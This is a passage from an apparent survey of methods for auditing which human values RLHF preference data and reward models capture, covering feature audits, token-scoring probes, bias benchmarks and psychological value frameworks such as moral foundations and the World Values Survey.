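PRISM and Community Alignment both asked people to start conversations about values, but they produced data about different things because the researchers generated the responses differently. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models, and its features mostly describe whether and how the chatbot engaged with a topic. Responses that wouldn't give an opinion on a controversial subject did 14 points worse, and those that asserted definite opinions did 8 points worse. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote four responses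 meant to reflect diverse values, and the features concern matters such as community ties, tradition, luxury and sustainability.

But even when responses differ on a value, people's choices may not show how much they care about it. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. About 75% of participants placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so indifference to the environment is an unlikely explanation. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found responses that brought up sustainability when nobody had asked about it. One user wanted help building a first website, and the losing response began with the environmental impact of the user's online presence. People may have been rejecting irrelevant answers, but a reward model trained on their choices could learn to score sustainability lower even in answers to questions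 where it matters.

Another feature contrasts "cultural/spiritual reflections" with practical details, and responses with the reflections did 25 points worse. Because the feature combines the two differences, the result can't show whether people disliked the spiritual content or just wanted practical help.

Preferences also differ between the datasets on matters other than refusals. Flippant jokes raised a response's win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. Reddit users favoured responses that took a critical stance and stressed harmful consequences, while participants in Community Alignment did not. Developers often train on a mixture of datasets, where opposite preferences could cancel out even though an audit of each dataset would find them.

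### How much the features explain

Movva and colleagues compared their features with a reward model they trained on the same data. They measured AUC, the probability that a model predicts a higher chance of A winning for a randomly drawn pair that A won than for one that B won. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Across five of the datasets, the features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766.

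On average the features achieved 67% of the reward model's advantage over guessing, ranging from 93% on LMArena to 30% on HH-RLHF. On HH-RLHF the features scored 0.587 and the reward model 0.789, so the reward model had learned a great deal that the features don't describe. Most of this gap arose before the autoencoder was applied, because a simple model using all 1,536 of the autoencoder's input numbers scored only 0.647. The features also don't reflect the prompt, which often determines whether a reply is considerate or evasive. Adding information about how each response related to its prompt raised the simple model's score to 0.674.

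Some participants in Community Alignment explained why they preferred a response. The method never used these explanations, so they provide another check on its features. In 5,000 comparisons, a language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the roughly four features active for that pair, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. The active features captured some of people's reasons, but about two in five explanations matched none of them. Some of these were too vague to match anything, such as praise for the widest range of interesting content. Others may have named a consideration that the 32 features lacked.

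### Why 32 features can miss a rare value

About four of the 32 features are active in each pair, so the average feature is active in about one pair in eight. Of the 160 features that Movva and colleagues list, only nine occur in fewer than 5% of pairs. Seven of those nine concern form, such as one-word answers, code formatting or replying to thanks. The other two, both in PRISM, are about abortion and Israel–Palestine.

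The method favours common differences because the autoencoder is trained to reconstruct all the pairs as accurately as possible. A feature that helps with one pair in 200 improves overall accuracy much less than one that helps with one in eight. If privacy mattered in only one pair in 200, it would be unlikely to get its own feature. It might instead be included in a broader one. In PKU-SafeRLHF, for example, a request for someone's home address could fall under "fulfills a harmful request instead of refusing".

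More features would help. On Community Alignment, raising the number of features from 32 to 128 increased the number of distinct ones from 24 to 72. Movva and colleagues still prefer 32, because the larger lists contain more repetition and did not improve AUC across the seven datasets. But AUC, like test accuracy, is barely affected by rare values, so a longer list could include several of them and have the same AUC. The 48 extra features might also be trivial, so someone looking for omissions would have to read them.

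The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers and conversations in languages other than English. They had good reasons, such as being able to check the results themselves, but the removals mean the audit provides little evidence about how much people care whether an answer is true, or about values they express mainly in other languages.

### Summarising choices as written principles

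A related approach uses a language model to explain the choices in words. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) looks for a short list of principles, a "constitution", that would let a language model reproduce as many of the recorded choices as possible. The paper measures success by agreement, the percentage of choices reproduced. The model generates principles that might explain individual choices. Software then groups similar principles, takes one from each group, tests these against the data and discards those that perform poorly.

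*Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) criticises the method for relying on what the model can infer from a single pair. A weak principle can also displace a better one early on, because the method chooses at random within each group. This is a serious drawback for rare values, although the method has the advantage that even one telling comparison can produce a candidate principle.

Movva and colleagues took the top ten features or principles from each method on each of five datasets. After controlling for length, 43 of their 50 features predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles missed the preference for unsafe responses on LMArena and the preference against sustainability in Community Alignment. They also tended to be broader, such as answering the question directly. When the researchers put both lists into one analysis, 34 features and 21 principles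 still predicted choices, so each method had found things the other hadn't.

A list of principles also leaves open how to apply them and, like a count of covered values, doesn't specify how much weight each one gets. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, kept the principles fixed and compared two ways of using them. One had a language model weigh the principles together, and the other combined them by vote. The two methods agreed on only 73% of comparisons.

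### From a gap in the data to a gap in the model

All these methods assume that a recorded choice reflects something the person values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that it often doesn't, because people asked for a judgment will give one even when they have no settled opinion. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from the data, the majority judgment about whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Expressed preferences may partly reflect careless or improvised answers, which can also obscure a value that other people hold firmly.

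Still, what an audit finds in the data can greatly affect the model trained on it. Movva and colleagues reversed the recorded choices in the 1,000 LMArena comparisons where one response most clearly refused an unsafe request, then trained a small reward model on the altered data. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a newer version of the standard benchmark, was 46.2%, compared with 8.9% for a model trained on the original choices and 25% for guessing. Accuracy on the other questions hardly changed.

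That experiment reversed a preference present in the data. Finding no trace of a value in an audit is weaker evidence of a gap in the model. The audit may have missed a rare value, and even if the data contain nothing about it, a reward model usually starts from a language model that has learned values from its pretraining text. It might penalise a response that gives away someone's address even if no comparison in its preference data was decided by privacy. To find out, researchers have to test the trained model on responses that differ in how well they protect privacy.

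## Probes of trained reward models

A reward model can score any text, including text unlike anything in its preference data, so researchers can test a trained model directly. They have scored every possible one-word answer to a question, related scores to labelled features of responses, checked what a model's internal summary of a text contains, and built pairs of responses that differ in a chosen respect.

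### Scoring every one-word answer

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words, parts of words and other short strings. The vocabulary is finite, so a researcher can try every token as an answer to a question. Christian, Kirk and colleagues did this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) with the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They tested ten reward models built from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama families of language models. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens and Llama 3's has about 128,000.

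Two small models from the same developer gave quite different results. The one built on Gemma gave some of its highest scores to "love", "felicity", "wonder" and "hope". The one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest and also gave high scores to "opportunity" and "discovery". The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of code.

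Both models also gave very low scores to some words for groups of people. The Llama-based model gave "homosexuals" the second-lowest score of any token in its vocabulary, below "jihadists". Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear disproportionately often in the unsafe responses that people rejected. An auditor working from a list of values might never have checked whether merely mentioning a minority lowers the score.

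However, a token's score depends on more than how good the thing is. Many tokens scored badly whether the question asked for the greatest thing or the worst thing ever, and a few, such as "depends", scored well on both questions. Common words also tended to score higher. After controlling for how positive or negative a word was, this held for five of the ten models on the "greatest" question and eight on the "worst" question.

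### Differences inherited from the language model

A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the contrast between "love" and "freedom" held more widely, using ten reward models and 54 prompts. Half the prompts asked for the best thing, combining three adjectives ("greatest", "best", "most good"), three endings ("ever", "of all time", "in the world") and three ways of requesting a single word. The other half asked for the worst thing in the same ways.

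The researchers scored words from two lists that psychologists had compiled. The first covers agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "family"). The second covers five moral foundations from a psychological theory of moral intuitions. For each model and prompt, the first list gave 263 word rankings and the second gave 2,040.

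| Words about | Family that ranked them higher as the best thing | Family that ranked them higher as the worst thing |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Llama | Gemma |
| Communion | Gemma | Llama |
| Care | Gemma | Llama |
| Authority | Llama | Llama |
| Loyalty | Gemma | Gemma |
| Sanctity | Gemma | Gemma |
| Fairness | Llama | No clear difference |

For agency and communion, Cohen's d was between 0.40 and 0.43. This measure divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread within the groups. If both groups follow a bell curve, a value of 0.4 means that a random draw from the higher group is higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time, so the Gemma-based and Llama-based families overlap a great deal. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency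 words. The Llama-based models still scored communion words highly but gave agency more weight than the Gemma-based models did.

The results for moral foundations are harder to interpret. A model family that values care more should rank care words higher when asked for the best thing and lower when asked for the worst, and this is what happened. But Llama-based models ranked authority words higher on both kinds of question. They may rate these words as more plausible answers to any question of this form. The same doubt applies to loyalty and sanctity, so the test gives good evidence of a difference in values only for care, agency and communion.

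The difference between the families exists before any reward model is trained. The Gemma and Llama language models assign probabilities to agency and communion words in the same pattern. To look for differences without a word list, Christian and colleagues used a result from the mathematics of RLHF. Training against a reward multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows with its reward, so the ratio between two models' probabilities can be read backwards as an implied reward. If Gemma gives a token probability p and Llama gives it q, their measure is

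implied score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

If Gemma answers "Love" 60% of the time and Llama 20%, the difference in logarithms is −1.1. Multiplying by the average probability, 0.4, gives an implied score of −0.44. A junk token with a probability of one in a billion under Gemma and one in a million billion under Llama has a much larger difference, −13.8, but its average probability is so small that its score is almost zero.

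In a comparison of a small Llama with a small Gemma, "Freedom" scored highest of 85,517 tokens, and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 tested pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters.

To check the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer the "best thing" prompts with one of ten authority words, such as "obedience", "tradition" and "duty", and then compared it with the original. On prompts held out from training, the measure ranked all ten words in its top ten, and words on the dictionary's other lists scored zero. This is good evidence that the measure can detect a strong preference someone has added. The test doesn't show whether the measure would detect a missing value, and it used a language model, not a trained reward model.

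Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same data with the same settings. They used about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, or between 13,000 and 106,000 from the Unified Feedback dataset. On Skywork, the gap between the two models narrowed over the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. The choice of dataset mattered little, but the gap shrank with more data and had mostly closed at around 100,000 comparisons.

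That figure may not apply to other models. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma one, and it still differed from both of the others after about 100,000 comparisons. Two reward models from another team, one built on each of the original families, differed strikingly from each other after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because their training method is designed to preserve more of the original language model.

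An audit of the preference data could not have found any of these differences, because the models were trained on the same choices.

### Relating scores to labelled features

One-word answers reveal little about how a reward model scores a full reply. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly features of ordinary replies go with higher scores, a quantity it calls feature imprint. It compared two versions of a small reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant. The earlier version was trained on three datasets, and the later one on those three plus HH-RLHF.

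A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, labelled the texts in HH-RLHF for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were values that the dataset was supposed to teach. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were things a reward model might pick up by accident. The researchers then fitted a formula with one term per feature:

score = α + β₁ × (feature 1) + β₂ × (feature 2) + … + error

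Each feature is 1 if the text has it and 0 if it doesn't. The constant α has a separate value for each pair, so the formula compares two replies to the same prompt. Each β is the imprint of one feature, the number of points that feature adds to the score if the other labelled features stay the same.

The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the earlier version to 2.09 in the later one, while that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The later model's scores ranged from −8.5 to 6.2. Protecting privacy was also among the features with the largest effects on those scores, although Movva and colleagues' audit of HH-RLHF had listed no difference that mentioned privacy. A reward model can evidently respond to a value that is missing from an audit of its data.

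These imprints are correlations, though. If replies that protect privacy also tend to be more polite, and nobody has labelled politeness, the privacy estimate will include some of the effect of politeness. The method also depends on pairs whose replies differ. GPT-4 Turbo found neither reply better on helpfulness and harmlessness in 73% of pairs. If paired replies seldom differ on a value, the estimate for that value will be very rough, however well the reward model has learned it.

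To test causation more directly, Revel and colleagues had another language model rewrite 1% of the data, changing the tone but keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with people's choices fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in sentiment had a clear effect. When a rewrite made the preferred reply less positive, the odds that the model would start ranking the pair wrongly rose by 13%.

Before any rewriting, the model scored the reply people rejected above the one they chose in 26% of pairs. Some of these disagreements may come from flawed data. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice in 86% of the pairs that both versions of the reward model ranked correctly, but in only 34% of those that both got wrong. People may have chosen carelessly in the second group, or GPT-4 Turbo and the reward models may share a blind spot, which checking one against the other would not reveal.

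### Testing the internal summary

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) test the internal summary h, which a reward model's final weights turn into a score. They keep the rest of the model fixed and train new final weights to predict a label, such as whether the response is harmful. If the resulting classifier does well on about 1,000 new responses, h must contain information about harm.

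Their benchmark, MRMBench, does this for six dimensions. The labels come from existing datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF for harmlessness and HelpSteer for the other five. The easy version has two labels per dimension and the hard version has three. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions on the easy version for the reward model GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B and for the baseline it was built from, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct.

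| Dimension | Reward model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 90.9 | 80.4 |
| Helpfulness | 71.1 | 66.3 |
| Correctness | 72.6 | 69.4 |
| Coherence | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| Complexity | 91.1 | 89.1 |
| Verbosity | 82.2 | 79.1 |
| Average | 79.6 | 75.2 |

The reward model did about ten points better than the baseline on harmlessness and only two to five points better on everything else. The baseline had also been trained on preference data, so the comparison can't show how much a model has learned before such training.

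Some of the high figures may mean very little. Ten reward models, ranging from 2 to 27 billion parameters, have exactly the same accuracy on complexity, 90.9%, as would happen if their classifiers labelled every response "basic". Because 87% of responses in the training data carry that label, a classifier could score well without detecting complexity.

Huo and colleagues found that no reward model ranked high on all six dimensions. They also trained ten reward models on different amounts of data and used each to train a chatbot. On every dimension, a reward model's accuracy on the hard version correlated above 0.8 with how often its chatbot's responses beat those of the untrained chatbot. But reward models that learn from more data probably improve in many ways at once, so the correlations don't show that information about any one dimension improved the chatbots.

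The method extends easily to new values. For fairness and ethics, Huo and colleagues had GPT-4o label responses from PKU-SafeRLHF and trained new classifiers on 12,200 and 10,000 examples, respectively. Eight reward models scored between 76.4% and 82.3% on fairness and between 69.5% and 76.3% on ethics. The researchers give no baseline figures for either value, so it is unclear how much the reward models' own training contributed to these scores.

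### Information that doesn't affect the score

A successful probe shows that a reward model has information about a value, but not that the value affects its scores. Suppose the internal summary has only two numbers, the second of which registers privacy. A response that keeps someone's address private has the summary (3, 1), and one that gives it away has (3, −1). If the reward model's final weights are 1 and 0, both responses score 3. The probe's weights are trained separately and could be 0 and 1, in which case the probe would tell the two responses apart every time, even though privacy has no effect on the reward model's scores.

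A failed probe is somewhat better evidence, because the reward model's score is a weighted sum of the same numbers the probe reads. If high scores reliably went with protecting privacy, a well-trained probe could at least copy the reward model's weights and predict privacy protection as well as the score does. But a probe compares responses to many different prompts, and differences between prompts could hide an effect that is clear between two replies to the same prompt.

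The more direct test is to change the feature and see whether the score changes. This requires pairs of responses that differ on the value being tested, and researchers have built many such pairs from material collected for other purposes.

### Pairs built from outside material

Gayane Ghazaryan and Esra Dönmez converted five existing datasets into pairs for *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, which they first posted in May 2026 as *Misaligned by Reward*. They tested 27 reward models and studied five in depth. Three of the datasets identify a better answer in each pair. The five models preferred the safe response in 84% to 92% of 1,183 safety pairs. They preferred the action that followed a social norm in 88% to 95% of pairs from Moral Stories, even though the prompt didn't state the norm. On ETHICS, a collection of moral judgements, the models were right 70% to 75% of the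 time.

The other two datasets test for social bias. StereoSet gives a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation of the same text. The results below are for Skywork-8B, a popular reward model, and are converted from the log-odds that Ghazaryan and Dönmez report.

| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Share in which the model preferred the anti-stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 36% |
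| Profession | 827 | 42% |
| Race | 976 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | 60% |
| All | 2,123 | 49% |

The overall figure looks neutral only because the model's preferences on gender and profession cancel out those on race and religion. The figure for religion could be chance, since it is based on just 78 pairs. The pattern on gender is common, with 12 of 16 dedicated reward models significantly preferring the stereotype and none preferring the reverse.

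Two tests that seem to measure the same value can also give conflicting results. WinoGender takes a sentence about someone in a given occupation and changes only the pronoun. ArmoRM-8B had almost no preference between "he" and "she" on this test, but on StereoSet it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models. A developer who ran only WinoGender might have concluded that the model covered gender fairness.

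A badly worded prompt can make a reward model appear to have a gap that it doesn't have. INF-ORM-70B had the highest RewardBench score of the five models. On the everyday judgements in ETHICS, it scored the acceptable action higher in only 39% of properly matched pairs when the prompt was a fixed, generic question, but in 99.6% when the prompt gave explicit instructions. Another model, InternLM2-7B, scored an irrelevant sentence above a relevant stereotypical one in 56% of pairs, which appeared to reflect a strong penalty for stereotypes. An instruction to continue the text cut this to 13%.

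Across the 24 models with published RewardBench scores, the scores had a correlation of 0.80 with average accuracy on the three datasets in which some answers are better than others, and −0.09 with the size of gender bias on WinoGender.

In each of these pairs, the test treats one answer as better no matter who is asking. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) built a benchmark in which the best answer depends on what the user wants. For each of 1,097 tasks, they had language models write four responses that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. They wrote a prompt to suit each response. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. Each prompt also has two paraphrases.

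Reward models adjust to what the user asks for, but unreliably. Of the 24 models that Zhou and Li tested, the best on pairwise comparisons got 70% right, and another picked the best of four responses 49% of the time. A model that ranked the four responses the same way whatever the prompt would get 50% of the pairs right and pick the best response 25% of the time. The model with the best pairwise result ranked all four responses identically across the three wordings of a prompt only 58% of the time.

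The five dimensions in RMGAP are all matters of style, and language models wrote all the prompts and responses. Zhou and Li note that the benchmark leaves out cultural context and users' backgrounds. Other tests draw these from surveys, and EValueSteer, for example, uses the World Values Survey. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared reward models with people's opinions on controversial topics and found that the models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly. Prompting the models to favour a group's preferences was not enough to fix this.

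### Values that nobody thought to test

Researchers create the pairs and labels in these tests to measure dimensions they have already thought of. *Rejected Dialects*, for example, tests dialect by comparing texts in African American Language with matched texts in White Mainstream English. On average, reward models agreed with human preferences 4% less on the African American Language texts, and they often gave those texts lower scores. A general accuracy test that didn't separate the two dialects would not have shown these differences.

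Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, in *One Bias After Another*, examined five high-quality reward models and found that they still had known problems with length, flattery and overconfidence. They also found biases towards the styles of particular language models and towards answers in a particular order. These are mostly failures of validity, since the models respond to things people don't value, but values missing from a model could go unnoticed in the same way.

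Even a dimension that MRMBench includes may be too coarse. Huo and colleagues acknowledge that harmlessness could mean different things in different religions and cultures, and that the benchmark doesn't separate these meanings. A model could do well on harmlessness overall but fail to recognise what one religious community finds harmful.

Exhaustive token search doesn't require a list of answers, which is how it found the low scores for minority groups. But someone still has to write the question, and few people would name privacy as the greatest thing ever. A reward model could penalise every careless disclosure of an address and still give "privacy" an unremarkable rank. Christian and colleagues also used an optimisation method to find high-scoring answers of several tokens, and saw similar patterns. There are too many possible paragraphs to test them all.

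Huo and colleagues' method might detect a missing dimension. For each of their six dimensions, they group labelled responses by the reward model's internal summaries of them and find the centre of each group. They then measure how far a new response lies from every centre. Some responses were far from all the centres, which they take as a sign that the reward model may be relying on something outside the six dimensions. A chatbot trained without such responses had a win rate of 62.5%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary training and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of responses at random.

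The distance alone isn't enough to identify the missing dimension. It is calculated from every number in the internal summary, including those given no weight in the final score, so a distant response might differ only in its subject or language. Someone would have to read the distant responses and work out what, if anything, they have in common.

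## Comparisons with moral-foundations and cross-cultural instruments

Psychologists and social scientists have spent decades compiling lists of human values and testing them in dozens of countries. AI researchers have borrowed several of these lists as reference sets, mainly moral foundations theory, Schwartz's basic values and the two axes of the World Values Survey. Borrowing saves an auditor from writing a list from scratch, but each list leaves out things people care about.

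### Moral foundations

According to moral foundations theory, societies build their different moralities on a small set of shared intuitions. In 2004 the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Haidt and others later set out criteria for a foundation. It should be common in people's judgments of others, provoke quick emotional reactions and appear in most cultures. There should also be evidence that people are born prepared for it, and an evolutionary explanation of why. People can care deeply about things that don't meet these criteria, such as what companies do with personal data, a worry with no obvious evolutionary history.

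The first Moral Foundations Questionnaire, published in 2011, had 30 items, and much of the data behind it came from visitors to an English-language website. Researchers disagree about how well it works elsewhere. Doğruyol and colleagues (2019) tested a 20-item version in 30 societies, both WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and non-WEIRD. They found the same five concerns in all of them, although the fit of individual items varied. Iurino and Saucier (2020) tested a 20-item version in 27 countries and concluded that the scores were not comparable between countries.

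Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, replaced the questionnaire with a new one that splits fairness in two.

| Foundation | What the intuitions are about |
|---|---|
| Care | Avoiding emotional and physical damage to another person |
| Equality | Equal treatment and equal outcomes |
| Proportionality | Rewards that match merit or contribution |
| Loyalty | Cooperating with one's own group and competing with others |
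| Authority | Deference to legitimate authorities and defence of traditions |
| Purity | Avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination |

People's scores on equality and proportionality were only weakly correlated, with an average correlation of 0.21 and a range from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. An auditor using the old list could have marked fairness as covered when a reward model responded only to merit. The word lists that Christian and colleagues used to probe reward models also treat fairness as one thing, so they have the same drawback.

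To build the new questionnaire, Atari and colleagues wrote 116 statements, such as "I believe chastity is an important virtue," each meant to measure one of the six foundations. They tested them in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China, and then in 19 other countries. At each stage they dropped statements that didn't correlate with the others meant for the same foundation, or that correlated with several foundations, until 36 remained. The paper's three studies included 8,672 people from 25 populations.

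This procedure can show that the six foundations are distinct, but it is badly suited to finding a seventh. Nobody wrote statements for a seventh, and the procedure would probably have discarded any statement that happened to measure one for not fitting with the rest.

Moral foundations theorists don't claim that their list is complete. They described the original five foundations as "surely incomplete", and later wrote that the true number might be 74, 122, 27 or five. Atari and colleagues name liberty, honour, honesty, ownership and efficiency as candidates they left out because agreement and cross-cultural measures were lacking. Leaving out honesty may be reasonable in a study of moral intuitions, but it is a serious gap in a reference set for chatbots.

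Other theories produce different lists. Morality-as-cooperation, the theory that morality is a set of solutions to problems of living together, has seven entries: family, group, reciprocity, bravery, respect, fairness and property. Atari and colleagues object that it omits purity, but their own six foundations have no obvious place for bravery. According to the theory of dyadic morality, every moral judgment stems from perceived harm. A reward model that responded only to harm would have full coverage under that theory but would cover only one of the six foundations.

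Purity is also hard to compare between countries. Two people equally concerned about purity may answer a question about it differently because of where they live. Atari and colleagues estimated how often each foundation's questions had this problem and set an acceptable limit of 25%. Purity reached 39.5%, and loyalty was just under the limit at 24.6%. All the participants had enough education to complete an online survey, and none came from small subsistence communities, so the questionnaire may miss concerns that are common there.

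### A reward function built from six scores

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, used the six foundations to demonstrate a way of keeping AI systems in step with changing values. Each person gets their own reward model, which is a weighted sum of six scores:

R(i) = w₁φ₁(i) + w₂φ₂(i) + … + w₆φ₆(i)

Here φ₁(i) is how strongly response i supports the first foundation, on a scale from −2 to 2, and w₁ is the weight the person gives that foundation, which can be negative. A jury of these models ranks several candidate responses, and a voting rule determines the winner. When values change, developers recruit new people and estimate their weights, which takes far fewer resources than training a new reward model.

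Freedman tested this on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries and chose their typical weights by hand. Her 16th-century traditionalists average 1.2 on purity and −1.0 on equality, while her 21st-century progressives average −0.6 and 1.2. The estimated models ranked pairs of responses the same way as the true models in 86% to 91% of cases. But the simulated people judged responses only by these six scores, so the test shows that the method can recover the weights, not whether six scores are enough for real people. Freedman also notes that psychologists have validated the foundations across populations but not across time.

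She proves a limit on how far a jury recruited over the last ω periods can be from the current population. The limit adds together the error in estimating jurors' weights, the error from using a finite jury, and at most (ω − 1)δ/2 for out-of-date jurors, where δ is the most that values can shift in one period. All of these distances are between sets of weights, so if people began to care about something outside the six foundations, the limit would stay the same even though the jury represented them less well.

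The six foundations stand in here for the basic scores that, in the full proposal, software would learn from a large set of preference data and developers would then keep fixed. That removes the dependence on a psychologist's list, but if a concern had no effect on people's choices in that initial data, the model still couldn't include it later.

Giving each person separate weights keeps opposite preferences from cancelling out, but a weighted sum of six scores still cannot capture some things, however accurate the weights are.

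If two responses have the same six scores, every juror is indifferent between them, whatever weights are chosen. For example, if two responses differ only in that one contains a harmless lie, no juror will prefer the honest one unless the lie changes one of the six scores.

The scores also don't record who benefits. In *Moral Expansiveness Around the World*, a study of 36 countries, Kirkland and colleagues (2022) note that some people give more moral worth to human outsiders than to animals and ecosystems, while others do the reverse. One reply might recommend housing refugees on a piece of land, and another might recommend leaving it to the wildlife. If both score 2 on care and the same on everything else, the formula treats them as equal, though the two groups would disagree sharply about which is better.

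People can also agree on how much a foundation matters but disagree on what falls under it. Atari and colleagues cite research in which Brahmins in India considered it immoral for a son to eat meat in the ten days after his father's death, because it violated purity. Someone elsewhere might care just as much about purity and see nothing impure in the meal, but the formula gives the meal one purity score for everyone.

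Finally, a foundation may count for or against a response depending on the situation. Suppose someone wants colleagues to stick together when they are helping people and to break ranks when they are hiding harm. If each response is scored on care and then loyalty, this person prefers (1, 1) to (1, −1), which requires a positive weight on loyalty, and (−1, −1) to (−1, 1), which requires a negative weight. No single weight can produce both preferences. Adding a term for care multiplied by loyalty would allow both, but there are 15 such pairs among six foundations, and each term would need data to estimate its weight.

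### Schwartz's ten values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values extend well beyond morality. They are self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Many people want stimulation, for example, even though a dull life isn't immoral, and a reward model meant to predict what people like should reflect that preference.

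Schwartz's 2012 overview of the theory cites evidence from 82 countries. He had considered spirituality as an eleventh value, but left it out because it didn't have a consistent meaning across cultures. That reason makes sense for a scale that compares countries, but not for a reward model, which has to predict what people want even when they mean different things by the same word. Obi and colleagues object that Schwartz's values describe general human motives but leave out things that matter when people deal with an AI system, such as information seeking and accountability.

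In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) used Schwartz's ten values to build a test for chatbots. They collected 104 questions that people had asked chatbots or other people, and had GPT-4o write five answers to each. An average of 46 people rated each answer on how similar it was to their own thoughts. The same people filled in Schwartz's 21-item questionnaire. If people who scored high on tradition tended to identify with an answer, the researchers linked that answer to tradition.

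They chose this method because they distrusted the usual one, in which a person or a language model labels the value a text expresses. When they tested items from two existing datasets on people, only 5% of the items from one and 10% from the other matched their labels. They attribute most of the mismatches to annotators' biases and stereotypes. Audits of preference data and reward models often depend on such labels. However, a text can be about tradition without appealing to traditional people, so some of these labels may accurately describe what a text is about even if they don't predict who it appeals to.

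Han and colleagues then measured how evenly their test covers the ten values. They calculated the share of items linked to each value, the standard deviation of the ten shares, and the ratio of the largest share to the smallest. If coverage were perfectly even, every share would be 10%, the standard deviation 0 and the ratio 1.

| Dataset | Standard deviation of the shares | Largest share divided by smallest |
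|---|---|---|
| Value Portrait | 0.042 | 3.69 |
| ValueNet | 0.077 | 9.76 |
| ValueFULCRA | 0.079 | 18.40 |

Value Portrait is clearly the most balanced of the three, but balance is different from coverage. Both measures take Schwartz's list as given, and deleting the rarest value from the list would improve the ratio. If a dataset had no items for some value, the ratio would be undefined because it would require dividing by zero.

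Some of the links may also be due to chance. Han and colleagues counted a link when the correlation was above 0.3 in either direction and statistically significant, and they found 549 among 5,200 combinations of answer and value. With about 46 raters per answer, chance would produce roughly 220 such links if no answer were related to any value.

### The World Values Survey and its two axes

The World Values Survey has asked people in about 100 countries about religion, politics, work and family life. Ten of its questions are used to build two axes named after the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. The traditional to secular-rational axis uses five, about the importance of God, the qualities children should learn, abortion, national pride and respect for authority. The survival to self-expression axis uses the other five, about economic security, happiness, homosexuality,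 signing petitions and trust in others. *World Value Survey Data* explains that each society's position comes from a factor analysis of country scores on the ten questions.

The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) claims that human belief systems "boil down to" these two dimensions of cross-cultural variation, despite many differences of detail. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the same dimensions to test reward models in *EVALUESTEER*. They argue that the two are a reasonable choice because they explain 70% to 75% of the variance in values between countries. They add that one more two-sided dimension would have doubled the size of their experiment.

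The practical argument is fair, but the percentage says little about coverage. Suppose a survey measures how much people in four countries care about three things, on a scale from 1 to 10. These are the invented averages:

| Value | Country A | Country B | Country C | Country D | Variance between countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious faith | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Respect for authority | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
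| Looking after one's children | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Religious faith accounts for 5 of the total variance of 6. A single axis for religious faith therefore explains 83% of the variance between countries, but it covers only one of the three values. It leaves out looking after one's children, which people in every country care about most. A value that everyone shares explains none of the differences between countries, so a method based on those differences will miss it, and a reward model that left it out would be wrong about what everyone values.

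The percentage also depends on which questions go into the analysis. Two axes can explain over 70% of the variance when the analysis uses only the ten questions that define them. *Exploring the Unknown* cites Inglehart's earlier analysis of more than twenty variables, in which two dimensions explained "over half" of the variance. Nobody knows what the figure would be for everything people value.

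National averages also hide disagreement within countries. *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* criticises treating a country as a culture, and points to consistent differences between progressives and conservatives within nations. Atari and colleagues found that moral values differed more between religious groups than between countries. Two axes could therefore explain every difference between national averages and still miss most of what people in the same country disagree about.

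### Whether reward models follow a person's stated values

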